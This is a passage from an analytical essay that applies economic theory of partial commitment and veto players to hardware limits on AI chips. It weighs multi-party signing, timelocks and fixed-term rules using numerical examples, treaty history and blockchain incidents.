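If we weight each cost by its probability, the terms that come from surprises cancel out, and the expected loss is p·b²/(2a). With the earlier values of a and b, this is 4p, so a 25 percent chance of amendment gives an expected loss of 1, a quarter of the loss under discretion. Each percentage point of credibility reduces the expected loss by the same amount, so a small gain in credibility brings only a small benefit.

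Keeping a rule can also do harm when people doubt it. In the same example, the public expects 1 percent inflation. If the bank then keeps inflation at zero, wages are too high for the prices firms can charge, output falls, and the loss is 2. Society is worse off than if everyone had believed the bank, even though the bank kept its promise.

Debortoli, Maih and Nunes (2014), in *Loose Commitment in Medium-Scale Macroeconomic Models*, got a different result when they applied the same kind of random replanning to a larger model. Their model, a widely used one of the American economy, includes sticky wages as well as sticky prices and six kinds of shock. They found that a central bank with little credibility gains little from a modest improvement, while a bank with high credibility loses a great deal from even a slight drop. In their model, losing all credibility would be as bad as a permanent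 change of about 0.47 percentage points in inflation.

Debortoli and colleagues contrast this result with Schaumburg and Tambalotti's, but the two papers measure credibility differently. Schaumburg and Tambalotti use the expected life of a plan, while Debortoli and colleagues use the probability of keeping it each quarter. Raising that probability from 90 to 95 percent doubles the plan's expected life from 10 quarters to 20, so the same increase in credibility can look small on one scale and large on the other. On the quarterly scale, Schaumburg and Tambalotti's main case is close to a straight line. Their case with equal weights resembles the later result, because a 75 percent chance of keeping the plan yields only 29 percent of the gains. The choice of scale can't explain the whole difference, though, since Debortoli and colleagues also give output a very small weight and still find a curve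 that rises late.

Taxes provide a test outside monetary policy. A government would like to promise low taxes on capital so that people invest, but once they have built their factories, it is tempted to raise those taxes. In *Loose Commitment*, Debortoli and Nunes assume that the government keeps its promises with a known probability in each period. When they reduced that probability from 1 to 0.75, most variables moved substantially toward their values under discretion. When the government broke a promise, it mainly raised the tax on capital. In the published version, *Fiscal policy under loose commitment* (2010), the average tax on capital income stays above zero even in the long run because the government occasionally revises its plans. Debortoli and Nunes concluded that full commitment was an unrealistic assumption for their fiscal model.

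Commitment comes in degrees in all these models, but they don't support a general claim that a little is nearly as good as a lot. The value of partial credibility depends on how far ahead people have to plan and how much a broken promise harms them. An investor in a factory is closer to B's position than a firm setting next quarter's prices is.

### When doubt makes an amendment more likely

In the discussion so far, raising the cost of an amendment has always made the rule safer. Obstfeld (1991) shows in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* that a cost that works well when people trust the rule may fail when they don't.

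His example is a country with a fixed exchange rate. The government may devalue the currency in an emergency, but pays a political price for doing so. Workers negotiate their wages in advance, and if they expect a devaluation they ask for more, since it will raise prices. High wages cause unemployment, and unemployment makes the government more willing to devalue. In the model, it devalues if

φ + k + u ≥ t,

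where φ is the devaluation people expect on average, k is a permanent shortfall in employment, u is this year's shock, and t depends on the political price. Because φ is on the left-hand side, a government that people distrust needs a smaller shock to push it over the threshold.

In one of Obstfeld's numerical examples, k is 1.5 percentage points and the political penalty makes t about 3.42. If people expect an average devaluation of 0.48 points, the government devalues once the shock reaches 1.44, which happens 13.5 percent of the time. If they expect 1.75 points, it devalues once the shock reaches 0.17, which happens 44.6 percent of the time. In both cases the average devaluation equals what people expected, and the political penalty is the same.

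Obstfeld measures the damage by how much larger shocks would have to be for a fully committed government to do equally badly. They would have to be 190 percent larger in the good outcome and 265 percent larger in the bad one, compared with 216 percent for an exchange rate that can never change. The escape clause is therefore better than a permanent rule if people trust it and worse if they don't. In another example, with a smaller shortfall in employment and a government less willing to accommodate it, only the good outcome is possible. Obstfeld objects that a government may not know which situation it is in, and that it would need detailed knowledge of the economy to set the right penalty for changing the rate.

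The same thing can happen to A and B. Suppose that signing an update lowers A's payoff by 0.2, and that A can't see whether B is holding back. If A believes that B is, A keeps the limit, because signing would gain it only 0.07 before the 0.2 is subtracted. If A believes B is already racing, keeping the limit means certain defeat, worth 0. Signing lets A chase, which is worth 0.36, or 0.16 after subtracting the 0.2, so A signs.

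B's choice likewise depends on A's. B prefers to hold back if it expects A to keep the limit, and to race if it expects A to sign. Mutual trust and mutual suspicion can therefore both be self-fulfilling, with the same chips and the same penalty. A penalty above 0.36 would remove the bad outcome, because A would keep its limit even if it thought B was racing. But A would be reluctant to accept a penalty that left it defenceless against a rival who cheated.

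This makes it hard to assign a single probability of amendment to a device. That probability depends partly on what A thinks B is doing, and a visible improvement in the safeguards may matter partly because it persuades each side that the other expects restraint.

### How much there is to gain

Economists also disagree about how much better commitment is than discretion. If the difference were small, it wouldn't matter much how quickly partial credibility closed it. Paez-Farrell (2023) takes roughly this view of central banks in *On the unimportance of commitment for monetary policy*.

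Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, firms with market power produce too little, so the central bank is always tempted to stimulate the economy. They calculate that welfare is much lower than it would be if the bank could commit to an inflation target. Schaumburg and Tambalotti had deliberately excluded this constant temptation from their model. In an earlier paper, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues (2024) asked whether central banks had solved the commitment problem or had merely enjoyed a few decades of unusually low political pressure to inflate.

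The same doubt applies to A's limit if it has lasted only because A never wanted a larger run. The race between A and B has already shown that the prize can be large.

### How much credibility B needs

A central bank can benefit from each small increase in credibility, but B has to choose between holding back and racing, so it needs to know how much credibility is enough. The following numbers are illustrative and serve as the base case for comparing safeguards.

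Compared with racing at once, B gains R = 1 if it holds back and A's cap lasts, and loses L = 4 if it holds back and the cap fails. If the cap's credibility is q, holding back is worth qR − (1 − q)L to B, which is positive only if

q > L/(R + L) = 4/5 = 0.8.

B should ignore a cap that has a 70 percent chance of holding, because the loss from misplaced trust is four times the gain from restraint.

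The ratio of 4 to 1 is an assumption, but it seems reasonable for a race. With Aarne and Petrie's values, B's loss is four times its gain if B puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at about 24 percent. The credibility B needs from A falls as B's estimate of that risk rises, from 0.86 at 20 percent, where the ratio is 6 to 1, to 0.71 at 30 percent.

Suppose B has to rely on the cap for five years, A would like to remove it throughout that time, and each year an update removes it with probability p. The cap survives all five years with probability (1 − p)⁵.

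| Yearly chance of amendment | Credibility over five years | Value to B of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.951 | 0.75 |
| 3% | 0.859 | 0.29 |
| 4% | 0.815 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.774 | −0.13 |
| 10% | 0.590 | −1.05 |

The highest yearly chance of amendment that passes the test is just under 4.4 percent. The cap is worth nothing to B until its credibility exceeds 0.8, because B can ignore it and race. Beyond that point, its value to B rises with credibility. A plan expected to last six quarters, which was very useful to a central bank, would therefore be useless here.

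This is partly because the example gives B only two options. If B could slow its own program a little while keeping a reserve of chips ready, it would get some benefit from a less reliable cap. The example also treats an amendment in the fifth year as no better than one in the first, although B would by then have benefited from four years of restraint.

Assuming a constant yearly chance of amendment is also a simplification, and it can mislead B more dangerously. Suppose the chance is 1 percent in each of four quiet years and 20 percent in the year when A's scientists report a breakthrough. Credibility over the five years is 0.768, so B should race. But if the breakthrough comes in the fifth year, B would see the cap hold for four years and might easily conclude that it was safe.

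The three safeguards that designers propose affect different parts of this calculation. Requiring several signers lowers p, because A needs the consent of people who may refuse. A delay before an update takes effect lowers L, because B can start to catch up while A's chips still enforce the old cap. A public log makes B more likely to notice the change in time to use the delay, rather than continuing to hold back.

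## Requiring several parties to sign

If A's chips accept an update only when several parties have signed it, A can no longer lift its limit alone. How much this should reassure B depends on who the other parties are and how many must refuse to block an update.

Petrie and Aarne use the term "k-of-n approval" for a rule that an update needs valid signatures from at least k of n named signers. In their pseudocode, the device checks the signatures one at a time, ignoring duplicates and any from signers not on the list, and accepts the update as soon as it has counted k signers.

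Suppose a device accepts an update only if at least five of seven designated signers approve it. An update arrives with six signatures, but one is from someone outside the group and two are from the same signer. Only four of the seven have approved, so the device rejects the update.

All seven keys count equally. If B holds one of them, the other six signers can raise A's limit without B. To block a change, B needs n − k + 1 keys, which here is three, because the remaining four can't produce five signatures. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, but two refusals would still leave the five signatures the update needs.) B could also get a veto if the procedure required everyone to sign, or made B's signature compulsory.

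### Consent from the party that relies on the rule

Suppose A and B must both sign any update. A asks to raise its limit to 10²⁷ operations, B agrees, and the chips install the update. A hasn't broken its promise, because it made the promise to B and B has released it. Similarly, a lender who forgives a debt can't complain afterwards that the borrower failed to pay.

B can ignore amendments it agrees to when it estimates how credible the limit is. It only has to estimate the chance that the limit will rise against its wishes, and if B holds a veto, A can't use the update channel to do that. A and B could raise the limit every year by agreement without giving B any reason to trust the limit less.

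The veto protects B only to the extent that B understands what it signs. An update that removes the delay on imported data might arrive labeled "performance fix", and B might approve it. B needs engineers who can read the code, and enough time for them to do so. A could also threaten B with trade sanctions unless B signs. The veto doesn't create this danger, because A could use the same threat to make B tolerate an open breach.

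Suppose A's co-signers are two allies that depend on A for their defence. The chip requires three signatures, as it would from three rivals, but the allies might not refuse to sign an update that A badly wanted. If neither would refuse, B is no better protected than it was when A held the only key.

Aarne and Petrie favour a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, all of whom must sign every rule change. They argue that this restricts changes to those with real international agreement. They also expect any major state without a veto to bargain for one, since it would fear a coalition of the others. Smaller states might form a bloc and share a single approver's key.

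Aarne and Petrie acknowledge a drawback of requiring unanimity. A new restriction needs everyone's consent, so the approver least worried about a risk decides how strict the rules can become. Adding approvers makes it more likely that one of them will be very relaxed, and slows every negotiation. But it also strengthens A's promise, because the most cautious approver decides whether a limit can be loosened. Aarne and Petrie also see some merit in supermajorities, which could stop a single state from using its veto to concentrate power. States might accept that arrangement if they didn't know which of them would be outvoted.

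### A signature that A can buy

Perhaps B can't get a key, and a neutral state, D, holds the second one instead. D doesn't want to help A and would refuse if A simply asked, but A can offer something in return.

Economists have studied this problem in contracts that a company signs with one party to influence another. *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) considers a firm that wants to keep a competitor out of its market. The firm signs a contract with its workers that commits it to produce so much if the competitor enters that entry would be unprofitable. But after the competitor enters, the firm and its workers would both gain from producing less, so they rewrite the contract. The competitor foresees this and enters anyway. The contract therefore does not deter entry if the firm and its workers have the same information.

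A clause that forbids renegotiation wouldn't help much. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) observe in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* that courts don't usually interfere when both parties want to replace a contract. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo held in 1919 that a clause forbidding a change "may be changed like any other".

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain why the problem is general. A contract with a third party changes what outsiders do only if it would make someone act against their own interest in certain circumstances. When those circumstances arise, both parties to the contract can gain by rewriting it. If they can renegotiate freely, outsiders should expect the same behaviour as they would without the contract.

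Requiring D's signature protects B only if A can't buy it. In the race described earlier, A gained about 0.07 by lifting its limit after B had held back, on a scale where the balance of power is worth 1. If D would lose less than that by signing, A can pay D enough to leave them both better off. A neutral state with no AI programme might lose little by signing, unless it too feared a catastrophe.

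B would demand much more for its signature. Holding back is worth 1 to B while the limit lasts and only 0.30 once A breaks away, so B would want at least 0.70, about ten times what A stands to gain. If A's gain ever grew large enough to cover that payment, B would be no worse off for accepting it, whereas a bribe to D would leave B to bear the loss.

These sums assume that A can offer D something it values. Gerratana and Koçkesen cite earlier work by Bensaid and Gary-Bobo, who found that some contracts survive renegotiation when the parties can't transfer benefits to each other. A signer that cares mainly about something A can't supply is harder to induce to sign.

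A commitment can also hold because one party lacks information that another has. In Dewatripont's model, the firm may have to keep production high if it or its workers have private information, because they can't agree on a cut that each side would have reason to carry out honestly. Gerratana and Koçkesen illustrate this with a bargaining game in which one player offers a division of some money and the other accepts or refuses. Refusing a low offer costs the second player 1, so nobody believes she will refuse. Before the game, she signs a contract to pay a third party a fee, which is reduced by 1 if she refuses the offer. Refusing then costs her nothing overall, so her threat to refuse becomes believable.

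If a mean offer arrives, she would like to renegotiate the fee and accept. The third party would agree if he could see the offer, since he is about to lose 1 anyway. But he can't see it, and he may think it was generous, in which case she would have accepted it and paid him in full. So he turns her down. The first player foresees this and makes a generous offer.

D might refuse A for a similar reason. If A says its larger run is safe and promises D a share of the proceeds, D may suspect that A is hiding something. But B can't rely on D staying ignorant or suspicious, because A can try to remove that suspicion by showing D its evidence. Gerratana and Koçkesen also give a second game in which the third party's ignorance makes no difference.

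B also has to worry about agreements it can't see. Every chip may list D's public key, but A can pay D in secret. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a hidden contract between a principal and an agent can commit the agent in dealings with others. He argued that it can't when everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems between the two and that they have the same preferences over income and effort. Where those conditions fail, as Katz thought they typically would, terms written for other purposes can commit the agent as a side effect. For example, D's signing agency might have to pay for any accident caused by firmware it approved. It would then have its own reason to refuse a risky update, and B would have some reason to trust it.

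### Signers who move together

Suppose three parties other than B must all sign, and each has a 0.3 probability of being willing to lift the limit in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent a year. Over five years the limit's credibility is 0.973⁵, or 0.87, which exceeds the 0.8 that B needs in the base case.

If the three parties always make the same decision, requiring three signatures adds no protection over requiring one. The chance that all three sign is then 30 percent each year, and the limit's credibility over five years falls to 0.7⁵, or 0.17.

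Most groups of signers would fall between these extremes. Suppose all three signers follow a shared decision in a fraction c of years and decide independently in the rest. The yearly chance of an amendment is then 0.3c + 0.027(1 − c).

| Share of years in which the signers move together | Yearly chance of amendment | Credibility over five years | Value to B of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% | 0.87 | 0.36 |
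| 5% | 4.1% | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 5.4% | 0.76 | −0.22 |
| 25% | 9.5% | 0.61 | −0.97 |
| 100% | 30% | 0.17 | −3.16 |

B should stop relying on the limit once the signers move together in more than about 6 percent of years. Adding more signers of the same kind doesn't solve this. If they move together a quarter of the time, the yearly chance of an amendment stays above 7.5 percent however many signers there are, and the limit's credibility can't exceed 0.68.

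Signers can make the same decision at the same time because they depend on the same government or because they react to the same news. A war scare might persuade three separate allies in the same week that A needs a larger model. A is also likely to be most tempted to break its commitment at such a time.

Shared equipment and staff can have the same effect. Owners of digital assets often protect them with k-of-n approval, and in some of the largest thefts, attackers got past it without breaking any cryptography. In 2022 thieves took more than $600 million from Ronin, a network that moved funds between blockchains. Withdrawals needed five of nine keys. One company ran four of the nine and still had an old permission to sign on behalf of a fifth, so breaking into it gave the thieves all five signatures. In 2025 the exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion after several people approved what looked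 like a routine transfer. They all relied on the same web interface, which attackers had altered to hide what they were signing.

Those nine keys and several approvers gave much less protection than one would expect from their number. For A's chips, each signer would need to build the firmware from source code on its own machines and compare the hash with that of the file it was about to sign. If every signer relied on A's engineers to tell it what the file did, the engineers could obtain all the signatures with one lie.

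The 0.87 figure also assumes that all the signers must be willing in the same year. But Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode has no expiry for signatures, so A could get one this year, another two years later under a different government, and the last in the fifth year. If willingness varies independently from year to year, each signer has an 83 percent chance of being willing at least once in five years. The chance that all three are is 58 percent, so credibility falls from 0.87 to 0.42.

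With rollback protection, the device would reject A's half-signed file after installing a version with a higher number, but A could avoid this by giving the file a very high number, such as 900, at the outset. A better solution is for the signers to insist on an expiry date inside the file, which the device checks against its own clock.

### Being outvoted

Requiring every signer to agree provides much of the protection in these examples. If any two of the three signers can approve an amendment, and they decide independently, the yearly chance of an amendment rises from 2.7 to 21.6 percent, and credibility over five years falls to 0.30.

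Giving B one of the three keys may not make the limit more credible. Suppose that A, B and D each hold one and that any two of them can change the limit. When A wants a larger run and B objects, D decides. If D is willing with probability 0.3 each year, the limit's credibility is 0.17, the same as if B had no key and A and D both had to sign. B might feel safer with a key, but it can't block a change that A and D both sign.

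Two signers can also put pressure on the third without changing any rule. Aarne and Petrie consider chips that lock unless the signers regularly renew the firmware. If renewal needs two of three signers, any two can threaten to withhold it unless the third gives them what they want.

State C has no key, so it is still exposed to a deal between A and B. Sharing a bloc's key would give C some influence, but its partners might outvote it on whether to sign.

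### Evidence from central banks

A government that makes its central bank independent can usually repeal the law that did so. Political scientists use the term veto player for a person or body that must agree to such a change. Philip Keefer and David Stasavage argued in *The limits of delegation* (2003) that independence should increase a bank's credibility more where politicians could override the bank only if several veto players agreed.

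They tested this on countries' experience with monetary policy and found evidence for it. In countries with several veto players, giving the central bank independence was more likely to make policy credible, and politicians were less likely to replace the bank's governor. Both effects were stronger when the veto players were more polarized. We would expect this from the sums above, since a coalition of parties that agree about everything can change a law almost as easily as a single party.

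Comparisons between countries can't fully separate the effect of veto players from other differences. A country where powerful groups dislike inflation may have more checks on its government and also leave its central bank alone. But the result about governors is hard to explain if only formal independence matters.

An earlier article, *Checks and Balances, Private Information, and the Credibility of Monetary Commitments* (Keefer and Stasavage, 2002), argues that veto players should matter for independent central banks but not for fixed exchange rates. A likely reason is that a government can often abandon a fixed rate without anyone else's approval. Veto players help only if the change needs their approval. B would gain nothing from a veto over A's limit if A could remove the limit another way, such as by updating the code that enforces it.

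Keefer and Stasavage also distinguish credibility from stability. They argue that the value of multiple veto players depends partly on how certain people are about the existing policy, and on who decides which proposals come to a vote. Both factors matter for chips. If A's first chips leave the factory without a limit, requiring unanimity lets A keep it that way by vetoing any limit B proposes. And if A's engineers draft every update, A can bundle a change it wants with a repair everyone needs, and B will have to accept or refuse the whole package.

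Vetoes can also obstruct the response to an emergency. Deborah Mabbett, a scholar of public policy, found that giving several parties a veto protects central banks from interference but can block the cooperation with governments that a financial crisis requires. Some central banks have used the legal limits on their powers to push politicians into helping. A state asked to sign an urgent security fix might bargain in the same way.

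Scartascini and Stein (2010), in *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, use the theory of repeated games to dispute that a system must give up flexibility to gain credibility. They argue that some countries can have more of both than others. Veto players who expect to deal with each other for years may approve a sensible change quickly, because each will need the others' consent later. A and B could perhaps do this for routine repairs, but it would be harder in a race that either side thought it could win outright next year.

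### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed to meet US export rules. The regulator published no technical evidence at the time, but it cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then published a statement rejecting all kill switches. He argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness for hackers to exploit, and that no single point of control should be able to disable a customer's hardware.

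Chinese buyers had no easy way to check the denial. Nvidia controls the firmware for its chips and operates under American law, so Beijing had to consider what Washington might order the company to do. The promise to the chip's owner that nobody would tighten the rules arbitrarily came from a single signer in a rival country. Even if the denial was true of the chips on sale in 2025, it didn't rule out Nvidia signing a more restrictive update in 2027.

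Since then, there have been more grounds for suspicion. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that can help data centres monitor their chips, including their location. The company stressed that customers would choose whether to install it, and again denied having kill switches. In 2026 Congress moved closer to passing the Chip Security Act, which would mandate tracking. Checking a chip's location is very different from disabling it, but a Chinese buyer might fear that a company required to track its chips could later be required to disable them.

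Requiring a Chinese institution's signature on every update would address part of this fear, because no update could reach the chips without its approval. It would do nothing about a backdoor already in the hardware, which could be used without an update. Reber's point about hackers would also still apply. A switch that needs several signatures is harder to misuse than one that needs a single signature, but attackers can still try to reach it.

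In *flexHEG*, a talk on the requirements for such devices, Dalrymple (2025) proposes that owners should be able to trust a device not to spy on them, whatever updates come later. He also wants the rules for approving updates to be updatable, so that control can start with one or a few states and spread to others without anyone making new chips. That could allow a start before rival governments agree on a list of signers. But the first signer would have to approve the update that ended its sole control, and until then the other governments would have to rely on its promise to do so.

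## Delaying changes and fixing terms

B may be able to tolerate an update it can't block if it learns of the update early enough. A timelock makes a device wait for a set period between receiving an authorized update and applying it. If A's chips have a six-month timelock and A's government signs a higher limit on 1 March, the chips keep enforcing the old one until 1 September. A fixed-term commitment is stricter because, until a stated date, the chips reject any change to the limit, even one that every signer has approved.

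Petrie and colleagues include fixed terms in the flexHEG design as "binding commitments". An owner irrevocably commits its devices to a ruleset for a fixed time, and the devices can prove to others that the commitment exists. If a chip's attestation also states an irrevocable expiry date, B knows how long the rule will last.

The term has to cover both the code and the 10²⁶ figure, because changing either can remove the limit. The drawback is that any bugs in the code also stay until the term ends.

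Timelocks and fixed terms both need a clock that A can't reset, because A could otherwise set it forward and end the delay or the term early. Petrie and Aarne mention two options, a secure real-time clock and a counter of the chip's working cycles. The counter stops when the chip is idle. They warn that if a chip needs a new licence every few months, its operator could secretly leave it unused and save the time for later. With a fixed term, this flaw favours B, because idle time prolongs the commitment. A cycle counter might therefore be good enough for A's promise to B, even though it is a poor way to enforce a licence.

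### What notice is worth

In the base case, B gained 1 by holding back if the cap lasted and lost 4 if it failed, so it needed the cap's credibility to exceed 0.8. If a timelock gives B time to prepare a large training run of its own, and this reduces its loss to 0.5, B needs credibility above 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.33.

In this example, notice raises the highest yearly chance of amendment that B can accept over five years from 4.4 percent to 19.7 percent, even though A is no less likely to lift the cap. At a 10 percent yearly chance, holding back is worth −1.05 to B without notice and 0.39 with it.

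Notice may also make A less likely to sign. Aarne and Petrie say the first defector's chance of victory depends on how quickly the other side finds out, and suggest it could be close to 50 percent if detection is fast. In the earlier race, A put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent and its chance of victory at 75 percent, and gained about 0.07 by signing. If B's preparations cut A's chance of victory to 65 percent, breaking away is worth 0.65 × 1.5 × 0.95, or about 0.93. That is less than the 1 that A gets from keeping the limit, so A doesn't sign. But if victory were worth 2 to A instead of 1.5, A would sign despite the notice.

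Notice only helps those who can act on it. State C, which has no AI programme, would lose as much after six months' warning as after none. Tom Lehman, who co-founded the blockchain project Facet, similarly argues in *Beyond Stage 2* that, for digital assets, a 30-day warning is a weaker guarantee than a system that no group can stop. He has a commercial interest in the question, but his point is correct for anyone who can't leave in time.

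### How much notice B needs

Lehman's example comes from rollups, networks that process transactions cheaply while a program on the Ethereum blockchain holds their users' funds. Whoever can change that program may be able to take the funds, so users want time to withdraw first. L2BEAT's *The Risk Rosette Framework*, a rating scheme for these networks, measures the exit window, the delay before an upgrade minus the time users need to withdraw. If upgrades take 30 days and withdrawals take seven, the exit window is 23 days. L2BEAT gives its top grade to windows of at least 30 days and its lowest to those under seven.

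The same subtraction applies to B, which can respond by starting to race. If B needs nine months to respond and A's timelock lasts six, B will still need three more months when the timelock expires.

The table below assumes that B needs 12 months and that its loss falls linearly from 4 with no notice to 0.5 with the full 12 months.

| Length of timelock | B's loss if A lifts the cap | Credibility B needs | Highest yearly chance of amendment B can accept |
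|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0.80 | 4.4% |
| 3 months | 3.1 | 0.76 | 5.4% |
| 6 months | 2.3 | 0.69 | 7.1% |
| 9 months | 1.4 | 0.58 | 10.4% |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 0.33 | 19.7% |

Giving half the necessary notice provides much less than half the benefit of giving all of it. The first six months of notice raise the acceptable risk by less than 3 percentage points, while the last three months raise it by more than 9.

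B's reaction time is hard to predict. B has to notice the update, decide what to do, move chips from other work, prepare data and code, and carry out the training run. This might take some months if B has kept enough chips and a team in reserve, but it could take years if B has to build a data centre first. A can use the waiting period to get its own run ready to start on the day the timelock ends, so B has to be equally ready by then.

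The seven-day delay that many rollups impose on withdrawals has a similar origin. According to notes of a 2025 discussion in the L2 Interop Working Group, the delay was meant to give people time to detect a serious attack on Ethereum, coordinate, and restore normal service. It was not based on the number of computational steps needed to settle a dispute, as people often assume. The group was discussing whether one day would be acceptable for less mature networks.

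B will also need longer if its own chips have the same limit and the same timelock. If B signs its own update two weeks after A does, its chips will be free of the limit two weeks after A's, which may be tolerable. But if updates to B's chips need A's signature, A could refuse and keep B's chips limited. It would be better for A's notice to start the timelock on B's chips as well, so that both limits end on the same day.

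A fixed delay that is long enough now may not always be. Aarne and Petrie describe a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so that a laggard may find it practically impossible to catch up. If that happened, B might lose far more by starting a few weeks late, even if the delay were still six months.

### Notice periods in arms treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences, had no end date. Either side could leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its "supreme interests", but it had to explain those events and give six months' notice. The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001, citing the spread of weapons of mass destruction (reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*), and its withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

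Two days later, officials broke ground on missile silos at Fort Greely in Alaska, where preparatory work had begun the year before (Boese, 2002, *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*). The notice didn't change the American decision. It may not have mattered much to Russia's security either. Putin called the decision a mistake but no surprise, and said it didn't threaten Russia because Russian missiles could penetrate such defences (Putin, 2001, *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*).

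Russia also had far more than six months to respond. The Pentagon planned to finish the first six silos by September 2004, almost three years after the United States gave notice, and Russia's defence minister called the American defences "virtual". B would not have that extra time, because A's chips already exist and A could begin a larger training run as soon as they accept the update.

North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, shows how a state can abuse a notice period. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea announced its withdrawal on 12 March 1993 and suspended it that June. On 10 January 2003 it declared that it would leave the next day. RFE/RL reported that North Korea claimed to owe only one more day's notice because it had stopped one day short of the deadline in 1993. According to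 NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, the general view is that the withdrawal took effect only on 10 April 2003, after a fresh three months. North Korea had already cut the inspectors' seals and ordered the inspectors out of the country in December 2002.

A chip could enforce rules about delays that the treaty's members could only argue about. If A cancels an update, the full delay should start again the next time. Otherwise A could let a notice run until one day was left, cancel it, and later install an update with only a day's notice. An update should also expire if A doesn't install it soon after the delay ends, because otherwise A could always keep one ready to install.

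### When a fixed term ends

In a small 2024 experiment, developers used a fixed term to remove their own control over an AI agent. The agent, TEE_HEE, posted on the social network X, and Phala's *truth of AI Agent* (2024) dates its launch to 29 October. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains that followers of such accounts can't normally tell whether a human is writing the posts. The developers therefore ran the agent in an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even its operator can't read.

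The software in the enclave changed the passwords on the agent's email and X accounts, removed linked phone numbers and apps, and ended every open session. It then produced an attestation that named the X account. It was set to release the passwords to the human administrator seven days after launch. Until then, the developers couldn't log in to the account even if they all agreed to.

They acknowledged that they could still unplug the machine, which would have silenced the agent. But A gains nothing by unplugging its chips, because a chip without power can't exceed its limit. Fixed terms therefore work better for promises not to do something than for promises to keep doing something.

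TEE_HEE's followers had no such assurance about the eighth day, and B would have the same problem at the end of a longer term. Suppose A commits to its limit for five years and B needs one year to respond to a change. B can safely hold back for the first four years. In the fifth, less than a year remains, so B should start preparing unless A has already renewed. If A then sees B preparing, A has less reason to renew.

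This is a milder form of the last-year problem in the race between A and B, where A could sign whenever it liked. A fixed term stops A from acting on its temptation early, so the commitment is at risk only near the end of the term.

Petrie and colleagues propose early renewal as a remedy. A could make a 24-month commitment and renew it every 12 months, so that at least a year always remained. If A failed to renew on time, B would know a year before the limit ended. In practice, this works much like a 12-month timelock. The main difference is that A has to act to keep a renewable commitment in place, while it has to act to escape a timelocked one.

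A and B also have to decide who commits first, since neither wants to be bound for two years while the other stays free. Petrie and colleagues suggest that they take turns, committing a fraction of their chips at a time. A might commit a tenth of its chips, then B a tenth of its own, and so on. If B stopped halfway through, A would have committed only one more tenth of its chips than B had.

### When nobody renews

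A fixed-term commitment can end because one party does nothing. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It had a ten-year term and allowed one five-year extension, which the two sides agreed in 2021 (Breaking Defense, 2026). Russia suspended its compliance in February 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the central limits informally for a year, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied. In January 2026 President Trump said, "If it expires, it expires" (DW, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

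The United States had to give six months' notice and state its reasons to leave the ABM Treaty, but it could let New START's limits expire without doing either. A ruleset that expires could likewise let A end its limits without notice or reasons, depending on what the chips do after the ruleset expires.

| What the chip does when its ruleset expires | Effect of refusing to renew |
|---|---|
| Runs without restrictions | A's limit disappears without anyone signing an update |
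| Locks | A loses the use of its chips |
| Falls back to a baseline ruleset | A can do only the work the baseline allows |
| Keeps the old ruleset | Nothing changes, and A can ignore stricter rules |

B should reject the first option because A could remove the limit by withholding its consent to a renewal, however many signatures an amendment needs. Locking protects B, but it lets anyone who can block a renewal threaten to shut down A's data centres. A baseline ruleset makes that threat less severe, although Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely. Keeping the old ruleset protects B's existing bargain and spares A the threat, but it makes later restrictions voluntary.

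Aarne and Petrie's basic design uses the second or third option. Each firmware version would have a limited lifetime, perhaps one month at first and longer once the code was stable. The short initial lifetime would let the signers correct early bugs quickly. If the signers couldn't agree on a new version, a smaller group of them, such as a majority, could extend the life of the current one.

The extension also creates a loophole. Suppose every signer approves a stricter limit, but A and enough friendly signers secretly sign an extension of the old version. A can install the new firmware where B is looking and keep the old firmware in another data centre. The chips there cannot detect that a stricter version exists. Attestation helps only partly, because A could claim that those chips went missing in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each signer's key in a device that numbers or dates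 everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

### The fastest path sets the delay

A delay also slows repairs. Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, lets holders of its COMP token vote on changes to its code, and a timelock delays each approved change. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that Compound's developers adopted this process partly to stop anyone from rushing through malicious code.

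On 29 September 2021 an update to Compound, approved with no opposing votes, introduced a bug that let some users claim far too many COMP tokens. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody could switch off the payments and that any change needed a seven-day process, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. He expected the error to affect at most 280,000 COMP, then worth about $80 million.

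Within hours of the bug's discovery, a member of the community proposed suspending the payments, but he later cancelled the proposal because it would have broken other services that relied on Compound. Voters unanimously approved a repair, which ForkLog (2021) reported then had to wait another two days. It took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug. According to the Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021), users had returned 163,000 of the wrongly claimed tokens by the following week, and about 200,000 were still outstanding. The total of these two figures is well above Leshner's ceiling.

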